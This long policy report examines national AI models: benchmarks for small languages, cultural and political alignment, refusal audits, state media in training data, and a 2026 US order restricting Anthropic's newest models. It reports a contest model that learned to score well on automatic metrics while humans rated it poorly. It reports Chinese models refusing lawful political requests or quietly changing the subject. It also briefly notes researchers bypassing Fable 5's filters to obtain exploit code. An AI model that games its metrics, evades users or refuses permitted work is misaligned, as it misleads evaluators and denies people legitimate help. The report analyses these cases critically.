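A model with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned for the task, also beat GPT-5.2 in a Turkish contest, according to FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026). Entrants had to correct translations of scientific texts so that they used the right technical terms from a glossary. Both models followed the terminology far less well than human experts did. A ministry could get similar results with its own legal or medical vocabulary. It would need a glossary and some corrected examples, not a national foundation model.

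Such leads can shrink quickly. Basque developers created Latxa, an open model adapted to their language, when no other open model handled Basque decently. New general models such as Qwen and Gemma are improving noticeably in Basque, according to xezpeleta in *zein hizkuntza eredu da hobea euskaraz* ("which language model is better in Basque"), who built a ranking to check whether they had caught up.

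### Tests of cultural knowledge

Most of these tests measure language or reasoning, so a model can do well on them without any knowledge of the country. The Icelandic leaderboard's questions on history and culture test that knowledge more directly. They were generated by GPT-4o from Icelandic Wikipedia articles, and people checked and corrected all 1,900. The best model scored 52.7, its worst result of the six tests. Frontier models evidently still lack a lot of knowledge about Iceland, though a system that can search Wikipedia would probably find most of the answers.

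OpenAI released a much larger test of this type, IndQA, in November 2025. It has 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The subjects range from food and everyday life to law, literature and religion. OpenAI recruited 261 Indian experts to write the questions in those languages, and each question comes with a list of points that a good answer should contain. An AI grader scores each answer against the list.

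GPT-5 scored about 35%, the best result at launch. The score is low partly because OpenAI kept only the questions that most of its strongest models had failed, so it doesn't mean that GPT-5 gets two-thirds of everyday questions about India wrong. This selection probably also lowers the scores of OpenAI's models relative to competitors' models, whose mistakes weren't used to choose the questions. The questions differ between languages, so a higher score in Tamil than in Odia wouldn't prove that a model's Tamil is better.

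IndQA suggests that a good cultural test needs local experts and questions that weren't translated from English. OpenAI's published comparison covered its own models and a few American rivals. India's government could ask Sarvam and BharatGen to publish their IndQA scores as a condition of further subsidy. A public body would be a better owner for the test than OpenAI, whose own models are among those ranked.

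The Estonian Language Institute owns a benchmark called *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu* ("yardstick for language models"), which includes tests of idioms, terminology and general knowledge. Its overall ranking can mislead because each model's score is the average of whichever tests it has taken, so a model that skipped a hard test may rank above one that took all six.

### Faults in translated questions

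Writing hundreds of questions in a small language is expensive, so many developers translate English ones by machine. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues checked samples from 12 Icelandic tests. Three of the researchers, all trained in Icelandic linguistics, labelled each item as sound, flawed or severely flawed.

The machine-translated tests were the worst. None of the three found a sound item among 250 from HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, and fewer than 10% of the sampled items from MMLU, the general knowledge test, were sound. People had translated WinoGrande, the fill-in-the-blank test, and adapted it to Iceland, and its sample had no severely flawed items.

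Some test questions contain obvious errors. One question about pasteurised milk names its inventor as "Louis Guðmundsson", apparently because the translating model had been told to give people Icelandic names. Another consists of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times. In a reading test supposedly translated by people, the right answer to one question is the country Turkey, but it appears as the word for the bird.

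Miðeind and EuroEval, a European leaderboard, both use versions of an American school science test that Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated. In EuroEval's version, 37% of the sampled items were severely flawed, compared with 7% in Miðeind's, so translation quality depends heavily on how developers use the model.

About 7% of the questions in Miðeind's version are faulty, so a model that answered only the sound ones correctly would score about 93%. The leading model scores 93.9%, which means the test may be unable to distinguish the best models from one another. But the faulty questions can't explain why GPT-SW3 scored 22.5%. Ingimundarson and colleagues didn't measure how the faults change the rankings, and their labels show only moderate agreement on some tests.

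*Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues, 2025) measured how machine translation of a test affects scores. Translation specialists produced an Estonian version of WinoGrande's 1,767 test items, which the study compared with two versions translated by OpenAI models. The tested models scored slightly lower on the human translation than on the English original, and notably lower on the machine translations. Up to 15.2% of the comparable items lost their meaning in machine translation, and giving the translating model more detailed instructions helped little. A country that relied on machine-translated tests would underestimate how well foreign models handle its language.

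Some translation errors raise scores instead. In one item, the model must decide whether beans or meat made a girl full. The machine translation used a singular verb, which in Estonian can agree only with "meat", so a model could pick the answer from grammar alone. The human translators reworded the sentence to remove the clue. They also corrected 89 items that were ambiguous or wrongly marked in the English original.

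### AI judges and leaked questions

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use a strong model to score outputs. These scores can differ sharply from human judgments. In the 2025 contest, automatic scoring put Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT first in nearly every language, but human judges put it fifth in Icelandic and gave it 3.2 out of 100 in Egyptian Arabic. Tencent had used similar automatic scores as a training signal, so the model had learned to produce output that scored well on them. Cohere's Command A had the same problem in Egyptian Arabic. The version entered for the contest got better automatic scores than the ordinary version, but human judges gave it 34.6, against 74.0 for the ordinary one. Automatic measures would often miss that an answer was in the wrong dialect.

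AI judges are more reliable for ranking models than for assessing single answers. In the multilingual exercise on writing, the best judges agreed with people about which of two models was better 95% of the time. On individual answers, they matched the human preference only about 57% of the time, counting ties. A ministry can use an AI judge to shortlist suppliers, but shouldn't rely on one to check a particular letter to a citizen.

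A model that marks answers may also favour models related to it. On the Icelandic leaderboard, GPT-4o wrote the culture questions and marks the answers, which could help models that phrase things as OpenAI's do. Simple mechanical checks avoid this problem. Steingrímsson and Sigurdsson, in *Scoring the Translation*, revised a test that looks for the correct sports terms in a translation, and found that its results agreed with manual evaluation of six systems. Such a test is easy to run once someone who knows the language has listed the terms, but it doesn't assess the rest of the text.

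Leaked questions are harder to detect. Anyone can download most of the Icelandic tests, so they may be in any lab's training data, and old competition problems have circulated for decades. Iceland also gave test sets directly to OpenAI. Even if OpenAI didn't train on them, using them to choose between versions of a model would tend to raise its scores more than its underlying skill.

Tests also become outdated. *North Small Translate* (2026), a paper from the Canadian company Cohere, reports human ratings of one strong system on texts from two contests. For widely spoken languages, the system had almost solved the 2024 texts, while the 2026 texts remained much harder. Cohere's researchers add that once real errors become rare, differences in automatic scores mostly reflect the scoring tool's bias toward certain wording. A country that supplies tests to a lab should therefore expect to write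 new ones every year or two and keep some of them private.

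## Whose values and political limits a model reflects

"Cultural fit" can refer to a model's knowledge of a country's customs, the values it expresses, or the political limits on what it will do. Knowing that many Indians avoid eating with the left hand is factual knowledge. Whether the model calls drinking alcohol acceptable reflects values, and researchers can compare its answer with what Indians say in surveys. Whether it will help someone organise a petition depends on limits the developer sets, sometimes because a government requires them. A project can succeed at one of the three and fail at the others, so a model that knows a country's customs may still answer moral questions as a foreigner would, or refuse to discuss the country's politics.

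### Comparing a model's answers with a country's

Most studies of values use the World Values Survey, which interviews national samples in about 120 countries on subjects such as religion, family and government. Researchers give a model the same questions and answer options, and measure how far its answers are from people's.

Early studies consistently found a Western bias. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a comparison of five GPT models with survey data, in which all five gave answers close to those from English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Later studies have reused a set of 2,556 questions that Anthropic researchers assembled in 2023 from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international polls. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) lists a 2024 study in which telling the model which country to represent improved the match for over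 70% of countries but didn't remove the Western bias.

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, repeated the exercise with newer models. They asked each of four models 101 questions for 13 countries, in seven languages. For questions with ordered answers, such as "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", the distance is the average gap between people's answers and the model's. In the results below, 0 means everyone agrees with the model and 100 means everyone is at the opposite end of the scale.

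| Model | Distance when asked in English, no country named | Moved closer when asked in the local language | When told the user's country | When told to answer as a person from there | When asked to predict that person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | about 34 | −0.5 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 31 | −1.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 36 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
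| Qwen3-235B | about 31 | −3.4 | −0.7 | 2.0 | 3.4 |

A negative number means that the answers moved further from the public's. Even a perfect model wouldn't reach a distance of 0, because it gives one answer and people disagree. If half a country strongly agrees with a statement and half strongly disagrees, every possible answer is 50 points away on average.

Asking in the local language changed the answers by 11 to 14 points on average, but brought them hardly any closer to local opinion. Wedgwood's results suggest that a foreign model doesn't take on Jordanian values just because someone writes to it in Arabic. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) also found that models leaned towards secular and individualistic answers in every language tested, though some gave more traditional answers in Hindi. Older studies were more optimistic. *On the Alignment of Large Language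 Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) concluded that the language of a question can significantly steer a model towards a country's opinions, but Wedgwood's results are a better guide to what users of recent models get.

The last column of the table shows that three of the four models did best when asked to forecast. GPT-5.4 evidently contains more information about what people in Jordan or India believe than its own answers reflect. A government service could use that information by wording its instructions differently, without a new model or new data. But the gains were mostly in religion, gender roles and attitudes to work. The models remained poor at questions about democracy and trust in institutions, which matter most for a government's own chatbot. Gemini gave a usable answer to only 79% of the forecasting questions, so its score is less reliable than GPT-5.4's.

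The 13 countries all use widely spoken languages, so the study doesn't cover any country like Iceland or Estonia, where models have been trained on much less of what people say to one another.

### Local models and their own public

India offers the best test of whether a locally built model comes closer to its own people. Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Foreign*, compared six models made for Indian languages with six general ones. They picked 94 survey questions on which Indians and Americans differ. For each question, they took the probability a model gave to each answer and calculated how similar this was to the spread of Indian answers and of American ones, where 1 means identical. They then worked out which way the model leaned:

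lean = (similarity to India − similarity to US) ÷ (1 − similarity between India and US)

The denominator is the furthest a model could lean on that question, so the result runs from −1, for a model that answers exactly like Americans, to +1, for one that answers exactly like Indians. If the two publics have a similarity of 0.6, a model that is 0.1 more similar to India than to the United States has a lean of 0.25.

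None of the models leaned significantly towards India. Sarvam-M, a 24-billion-parameter model that Sarvam adapted from a Mistral model, leaned 22% of the way towards the United States, further than the original. When asked in Hindi, two of the smaller Indian models leaned towards India, but only by 7% and 4%.

On a second measure, built from ten World Values Survey questions asked in English, the average American was closer to the average Indian than any of the six Indian models was. Adaptation didn't reliably teach the models facts about India either. Sarvam-M correctly answered 79% of a set of questions on Indian customs, compared with 81% for the Mistral model it was adapted from.

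Agarwal and colleagues also asked 115 Indians to write short essays on subjects such as their favourite food and festival. Some wrote with suggestions from Sarvam-M, some with suggestions from GPT-4o and some without AI. Both models' suggestions made the writing more Western, or made India sound exotic.

These results count against the claim that a local model automatically reflects local values, but they cover only one kind of local model. The six models tested had between 7 and 24 billion parameters, and at least four were adapted from foreign models. Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model, trained from scratch, came out later. The comparison with frontier models is also limited, because GPT-4o was the only one in the study and Agarwal and colleagues couldn't get the probabilities from it that the 94-question test needs. There seem to be no similar tests comparing the Gulf's models with the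 views of their own publics.

Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of text rooted in Indian culture, especially pre-training text. Post-training is probably responsible too. A model trained on translated English examples, as GPT-SW3 and Jais 3 partly were, learns to answer in the local language the way an assistant designed for Americans would.

### Should a model repeat what most people think?

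One of the 94 questions asks whether military rule would be a good way of governing the country. In the survey, 53% of Indians called it very good or somewhat good, compared with 17% of Americans. Sarvam-M gave 98% of its probability to "very bad". This is a failure by the study's measure. But India is a democracy, and few of its officials would want a state-funded chatbot to recommend military rule because most survey respondents approved of it.

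On another question, about how much of a danger Iran's government is to peace, Sarvam-M gave 48% to "a great danger", close to the American figure of 51% and far from the Indian figure of 13%. This is a more convincing example of a foreign default, since Indians have their own relations with Iran and no reason to adopt America's. A model could avoid both problems by describing the range of opinion in the country when users ask about a disputed subject. The forecasting results suggest that frontier models can already do some of this.

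Training a model to match the national average can make it represent people with other views less well. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) tuned models on survey answers from 14 countries and found that they came closer to each country's overall views but reflected less of the diversity within it. The risk is greatest for minorities. A model tuned to average Indian opinion could be further from the views of Indian Christians or people in Kerala than the foreign model it replaced.

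A model could match a country perfectly on the World Values Survey and still give its people advice they would find odd. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in standard values questionnaires, then said what they would put first in concrete situations, such as a family disagreement. The questionnaires predicted these choices only weakly, and the same person's priorities could reverse from one topic to another.

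Yao and colleagues also warn that people's preferences between two answers may not reveal their values, because a rater may prefer an answer for its fluency or accuracy. When Iceland's 40 volunteers chose the best of GPT-4's answers, they probably taught it a lot about good Icelandic and much less about what Icelanders value. A country that wants to pass on its values to a foreign lab's model would have to ask its volunteers about them explicitly. It would also need a wide range of people, since Yao and colleagues found that models asked to imagine members of a culture reproduced some groups' views more than others'.

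### Audits of political refusals

Political limits are easier to test than values, because a refusal is usually obvious. But a refusal rate doesn't show which subjects a model refuses. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked several systems from July to September 2025, using Wikipedia articles. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time and GPT-5 1.2%, while China's DeepSeek refused 2.5% of the time in English and 2.7% in Chinese. DeepSeek's rates fell between those of the two OpenAI models, but the subjects it refused included freedom of speech in China and the political persecution of intellectuals.

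China's 2023 rules for AI services require companies to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such rules leave a recognisable pattern in models, using four American models, four Chinese ones and two smaller open-weight ones.

Chinese models refused more than American ones, and the difference was 18 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones. But this result is weak. Of all the ways to split the eight models into two groups of four, about a quarter produced a difference at least as large. Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini, two permissive American models, removed it entirely. The political requests also asked for help with things like rigging an election or censoring the press, so refusing them might be good behaviour.

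Their second experiment is much better evidence. The researchers wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and set each one in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the version set in China. General caution can't explain the difference, because the versions were otherwise identical.

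The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests that would help people act together, such as organising a public petition, than requests that only expressed an opinion. This was true even when the activity supported the government. Earlier research found that censors on Chinese social media had the same priority, often leaving harsh criticism online but removing posts that could bring people onto the streets. But the models were less selective and also refused some plain criticism. When asked in Chinese, they more often changed the subject instead of openly refusing, which a user might not notice.

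The pattern might come from the companies' rules, the text they trained on, or both, but the experiment can't show which. The source matters to other countries because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a restriction in a company's online service affects only people who use that service, while one in the weights affects anyone who uses the model. They found the difference between China and elsewhere among open-weight models too. A government that adapts Qwen or another Chinese model for its citizens should therefore check which restrictions it has inherited. Retraining can help. Thomson Reuters' retrained version of Qwen scored far higher on political neutrality than the original.

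Such audits have focused on American and Chinese models, and published audits of Gulf or Indian models are hard to find. This is a serious gap because governments present Falcon, Jais and Sarvam's models as expressions of national culture. The China experiment would be easy to adapt. Researchers could ask Falcon for help organising a petition in Abu Dhabi, in Oslo and in an invented city, or ask Sarvam's model about a protest in Delhi and one in Dhaka. They would need only the downloaded weights and a few native speakers. It is reasonable to suspect that Gulf models enforce their governments' political limits and to assume that Indian models don't, but both ideas are untested.

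### State media in the training text

A government can also influence models it does not own by publishing a lot of text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collected 118 million articles from state media, meaning outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences, and measured how much of the web text used for training comes from them. The share was substantial in several languages with little text online, reaching 17.8% for Uyghur. A lab that wants to support such a language has little other text with which to reduce that share.

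This text seems to affect what models say. Liu and colleagues cite work by Waight and others in which exposure to state media led models to give more favourable portrayals of the institutions and leaders those media promote. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) cites related research in which models using a country's language were more favourable to its government when the press there was less free.

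AI systems that search the web have the same weakness. The study found that 16.7% of the news citations it compared went to state-controlled outlets when users asked in the country's own language, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. Questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations to Russian state media as questions in English. This may be partly because state broadcasters publish mostly in their national language, while foreign reporting on the country is often in English. The kind of public outlet a country has also matters. State-controlled media had a larger share of news traffic in countries with less press freedom, and public service broadcasters had a larger share in countries with more.

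These findings weaken the idea that a foreign model only imposes American views. An American chatbot may give more of the Kremlin's view when asked a question in Russian than when asked the same question in English. The findings also give governments another reason to supply data to foreign labs. A small democracy can use its archives and independent newspapers to balance whatever else is online in its language. But a government that controls its press can offer labs a large, clean, well-organised collection of its own propaganda, and a lab without speakers of the language might accept it.

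Developers can filter such text out, as the Latvian company Tilde did for an open model designed to treat European languages more equally. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing Russian-language text on some topics because Russian law suppresses opposing views on subjects such as the war in Ukraine, leaving mostly the state's version online. The paper also cites a network of over 190 websites, discovered in 2024, that spread pro-Russian propaganda across Europe, and an audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories about a third of the time.

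Latvia has more reason than a Californian company to look for this problem, which is a good argument for local developers. But the filter controls which political text a model learns from, and a less democratic government could use the same program to remove opposition newspapers from the training data.

### What a government can set on each route

Besides the training text and post-training, developers have two cheaper ways to determine a model's values and limits, both of which they can change in an afternoon. *System instructions* are text that a company or customer places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. *Filters* are separate programs that check the question or the answer and can block either.

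| Route | Training text | Post-training | System instructions | Filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a foreign service | No control | Only if the lab agrees | Can write its own, within the lab's rules | Can add its own to its own service, but can't remove the lab's |
| Supplying data | Can offer texts, which the lab may ignore | Can offer ratings, which the lab may ignore | No control | No control |
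| Adapting an open-weight model | Can add texts, but can't take out what the model has already learned | Full control | Full control | Full control |
| Training from scratch | Full control | Full control | Full control | Full control |

"Full control" means that nobody else can overrule the government, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will reflect the values the government wants. The Indian models show that adaptation can change a model's values very little when nobody sets out to change them. Lu and colleagues describe another option, in which a government licenses a company's base model and post-trains it on its own machines. The government would have most of the control it would get from adapting an open-weight model, but the licence may set limits.

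The choice of route affects refusals less than it seems to. A ministry that uses ChatGPT's underlying model through its own app can block any subject with a simple filter, without asking OpenAI. It can't make the model more permissive than OpenAI allows, and it can't change what citizens see when they use the ordinary ChatGPT. Of the four routes, supplying data gives a government the least direct control, but it is the only one that can influence the product most people use.

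### OpenAI's rules on localisation

OpenAI's public rules determine how far that product may differ between countries. Under these rules, localisation can't change the substance of the facts, but the detailed wording contains two exceptions, both of which governments could use.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, ranks rules and instructions in levels. Root rules rank highest, and nobody outside the company can override them. System rules come next, followed by instructions from developers who build on the models, instructions from users, and finally "guidelines", which are easily overridden. In OpenAI's own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, localisation may never override anything above the guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance".

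The first exception is the law. A government can't make ChatGPT praise its policies just by asking OpenAI, but if its parliament or ruler makes certain statements illegal, OpenAI may have to leave them out. OpenAI promises that each affected answer will still state what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it, and that ChatGPT will identify anything added to comply with the law. The rules don't specify which laws OpenAI would refuse to obey, but they prohibit, for all its models, uses that erode "participation in civic processes".

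The second exception is that the rules on localisation and disclosure are mandatory only for consumer products. OpenAI encourages companies and public bodies that build on its models, or that buy ChatGPT for their staff, to follow them too. A version made for a government's internal use, like the one reported for the UAE, might fall into this group. The ban on altering the balance of facts would then be only a recommendation, and civil servants might not learn what their chatbot leaves out. OpenAI's ban on persecution, mass surveillance and manipulation would still apply.

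In explaining its approach, OpenAI also promises never to use system instructions to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. This is useful because system instructions are the easiest way to slant a model and the hardest for users to see. The promise again covers only the company's own products.

OpenAI reorganised the *Model Spec* in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to what people intend. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions and reports that the basic commitments, including the one on localisation, did not change. OpenAI can still rewrite these commitments, but few governments have published equally specific rules for their own models. A citizen of an absolute monarchy may have more protection from OpenAI's rules than from anything the state has written.

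### Who decides, and who can check

A national model can protect people from foreign assumptions about their country, religion or neighbours. Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face argued in Coda Story that builders of a sovereign model can choose sources and dialects from their own country. But somebody has to decide which sources and whose dialect to use, and governments have long made such choices for their own purposes.

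Kayser-Bril (2026), in *Large language models as attributes of statehood*, notes that the Soviet Union required its languages to use the Cyrillic alphabet in the mid-1930s because other scripts looked seditious. Modern language projects also have political aims. Spain has budgeted €1 billion over five years for its languages, partly to win the market for AI services in Latin America. Kayser-Bril suggests that the plan's support for Basque and Catalan may also help Madrid outdo regional governments that want independence. The policy analyst Aliya Bhatia told Coda Story that India's push to make Hindi a national language comes at the expense of other languages, which is a reason to examine how the training text in India's subsidised models is divided among the 22 languages.

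Some minorities would prefer that nobody build a model for them. One model built without government funding is fluent in Romani, and some Roma worried that the police could use it to eavesdrop on them. Te Hiku's licence addresses the same fear by banning surveillance. A state that trains a model in a minority's language without the minority's agreement gets a tool for both public services and monitoring.

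Democratic procedure helps here, and so does dividing the work. A government can pay for a model but leave the sources, refusal rules and tests to a body it doesn't direct, such as a national library or language institute. The Estonian Language Institute comes close to this arrangement. It tests models for their resistance to propaganda as well as for their Estonian, although it also collects the data. Projects shared between countries have an additional safeguard because no single government can dictate the result. However, their decisions are slower, and Luccioni expected European partners to argue over how much Basque or Finnish to include.

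Outsiders also need to test the model. Liu and colleagues observe that researchers can find and count deleted posts on social media, but when a chatbot refuses a question, only the person who asked sees the refusal. Open weights largely solve this problem for the model itself, but they don't reveal the instructions and filters in a government's own service. Fanar's filter for harmful and culturally unsuitable content, for example, is a separate program from its language model. A government that wanted to be trusted could publish its instructions and the categories its filters block, and let independent researchers question both the live service and the downloaded model. If only the live service refused a subject, the government or its contractor would have chosen to block it.

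## What happens when a foreign supplier restricts access

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer that evening. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* reported that the order was, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at specific AI models. It covered every foreign country, including those that had given data to American labs or trained their own models.

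### The shutdown of Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, came with filters that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions and went only to approved organisations, which use it to find weaknesses in software before attackers do.

Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable 5's filters. They got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor failure, because weaker models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. American officials were more worried. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), one said that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and wanted the models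 locked down until the government had strengthened its own security.

The Commerce Department's letter required a licence before Anthropic could give any foreign person access to Fable 5, inside or outside the United States. The letter gave no details of the security concern and applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Its older models remained available.

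American organisations got access back first. On 26 June the department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), and Anthropic restored it for a group of US organisations while its foreign partners waited. The controls on both models ended on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

Anthropic had to make commitments to the US government to get the controls lifted, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. It promised to let officials test its most capable models before release, and it added a filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The new filter also flags harmless coding requests more often, so foreign customers got back a slightly more restrictive product, on terms that Anthropic and the US government had agreed without them.

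Few customers can have depended on Fable 5, because it had been on sale for only three days when the order came. A similar order against a model that a country's health service had used for a year would do far more damage. Many people abroad seem to have drawn that conclusion. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes the main international reaction as concern that the United States held a "kill switch" over AI models.

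### Who gets the strongest models

The June order was sudden, but labs had already begun to limit who could use their strongest models. Under managed access, a lab releases a model only to approved users or countries. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos to about 50 partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. In June it said it would add about 150 organisations, most of them providers of critical infrastructure, in more than 15 countries. Each had to meet the company's security requirements.

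Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, the White House asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of approved customers. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Customers needed government clearance, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). About 20 companies had been cleared when the preview began on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July.

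The US government had no settled procedure for restricting access to models. An executive order earlier in June had set up voluntary testing of new models and avoided a licensing system, yet the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic within days. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the result as an "ad hoc regulatory environment". Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law with a transparent process. Such a law would also help foreign governments see what might trigger a cut-off.

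Managed access continued after the two disputes ended. *OpenAI expands Daybreak with specialist cyber model* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI split its cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, into two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue gives approved users OpenAI's general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. Daybreak Red adds models, including the specialist GPT-5.6-Cyber, for riskier tasks such as testing whether attackers could exploit a flaw. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026).

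Access has also become a tool of diplomacy. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, cites reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the Japanese government during a visit that selected Japanese banks would get access to Mythos. The essay compares this with the F-35 fighter jet, which the United States shares on terms that vary by ally. It also points out that a supplier could restrict a country's access without cutting it off completely, by giving customers there slower service or a smaller allowance of tokens.

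Most of these restrictions concern skills useful for hacking or biology, so they matter little to a ministry that wants letters drafted in good Icelandic. But Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were general models, and restricting them delayed any improvement they offered in ordinary work, including work in small languages.

### Did Iceland's data earn it priority?

On 4 November 2026 Iceland's government announced that Umbra, the state's information technology service centre, and CERT-IS, the national cybersecurity response team, had received access to a specialised OpenAI model. *Iceland Brings AI Into Cyber Defense* (Teige, 2026) reports that the access came through Government Trusted Access for Cyber, a screening programme connected to Daybreak.

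Nothing public shows that Iceland earned any priority by supplying 4 billion words of Icelandic. Ukraine's government was offered Daybreak access six weeks earlier, on 23 September. OpenAI explained that offer by the cyberattacks Ukraine faces from Russia, and noted that the country's response team had handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025. *OpenAI, Ukraine partner on 'Daybreak' program to protect power grids* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company pledged more than $1 billion in subsidised tools and resources. Security need and political importance seem enough to explain Ukraine's priority.

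Anthropic's choices don't suggest that language policy affects access either. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, quoting a news report on the June expansion, lists 14 countries. They include Sweden and India, which fund their own models, and New Zealand, where Te Hiku Media refused to sell its recordings. Iceland isn't on the list, but the list is incomplete, and Iceland had supplied its data to OpenAI, not Anthropic. Anthropic was looking for organisations that run important infrastructure, and a country's language data doesn't affect whether it has them.

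Years of cooperation may still have helped informally, since Icelandic officials and OpenAI staff already knew one another, though that advantage would be hard to detect from outside. But OpenAI couldn't have given Iceland access to GPT-5.6 on its own authority, because in June the US government approved each of the companies that could use the model. Washington can therefore block the early access that a lab promises a government in return for data.

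### Prices, terms and versions

Labs change their commercial terms far more often than governments intervene, and some of these changes help customers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a 20% price cut from Fable 5.1, from $10 to $8 per million input tokens and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic could reverse the cut.

Changes to data terms can matter more to a public body than price. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could study attempts to get around its filters. A court or hospital whose rules forbid leaving records with a foreign company could not have accepted this. Anthropic added new privacy safeguards for business users in September, which shows that suppliers respond to complaints but customers have to wait.

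Vendors tend to retire old model versions once they have replacements, which can be a particular problem for small languages. Anthropic released two successors to Fable 5 within six months. A newer model is usually better overall, but it can be worse in a language its developers rarely test, as Miðeind found when it compared two Claude models in Icelandic. If the vendor then retires the older model, users of that language are left with a worse one, even though most other customers benefit from the change. A country can protect itself a little by testing each new version itself before it switches.

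### How independent are the national models?

Building a national model is supposed to remove these risks. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, keeps an index of government-backed projects that are tied to national strategy and put significant public money into domestic computing, models or data. By June 2026 it listed 184 projects in 67 countries, up from one project in January 2023. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, 59% of the projects concern infrastructure, 32% models and only 9% data.

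Pablo Chavez, who co-wrote the index, analysed its language models in Chavez (2026), *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, using data from January. The index then listed 50 such efforts, and 40 of them disclosed how they were built:

- 17 trained a model from scratch.
- 19 adapted one or more open-weight models.
- 4 did both.

Some of the 23 projects that adapted an existing model used more than one, for a total of 36 uses. Meta's Llama accounted for 14 of these, models from France's Mistral for 7, Google's Gemma for 6, Alibaba's Qwen for 5 and OpenAI's Whisper for 3. Llama, Gemma and Whisper, which are American, made up 23 of the 36, or nearly two-thirds.

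That figure slightly overstates the dependence, because a project that adapted three American models counts three times, and because Whisper recognises speech rather than writing text. The ten projects that disclose nothing could shift the proportions in either direction. Even so, more than half of the 40 started from someone else's model.

A growing share of model projects train from scratch. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) puts the share at about 40% and attributes part of the growth to fear of being cut off by foreign suppliers. The index itself gives a lower figure, 21 out of about 63 projects, or a third. All these models are well behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion.

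Some countries reduce their reliance on American models by using Chinese ones. One project used Qwen as a base before 2025, and one new project did so in each quarter of that year. The UAE used it for K2-Think, a reasoning model released a few months after the country announced Stargate UAE with OpenAI. American export controls had delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, and the country built its national model with technical help from the Chinese company 01.AI. If the base model was proprietary, as reported, Kazakhstan would need 01.AI's cooperation to get a newer one.

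### Chips and clouds

A country that trains a model from scratch avoids depending on foreign base models, but usually not on foreign chips. For example, South Korea's A.X K1, one of the most ambitious national models, has 519 billion parameters. A consortium led by the phone company SK Telecom trained it from scratch in 73 days, using as many as 1,536 Nvidia chips.

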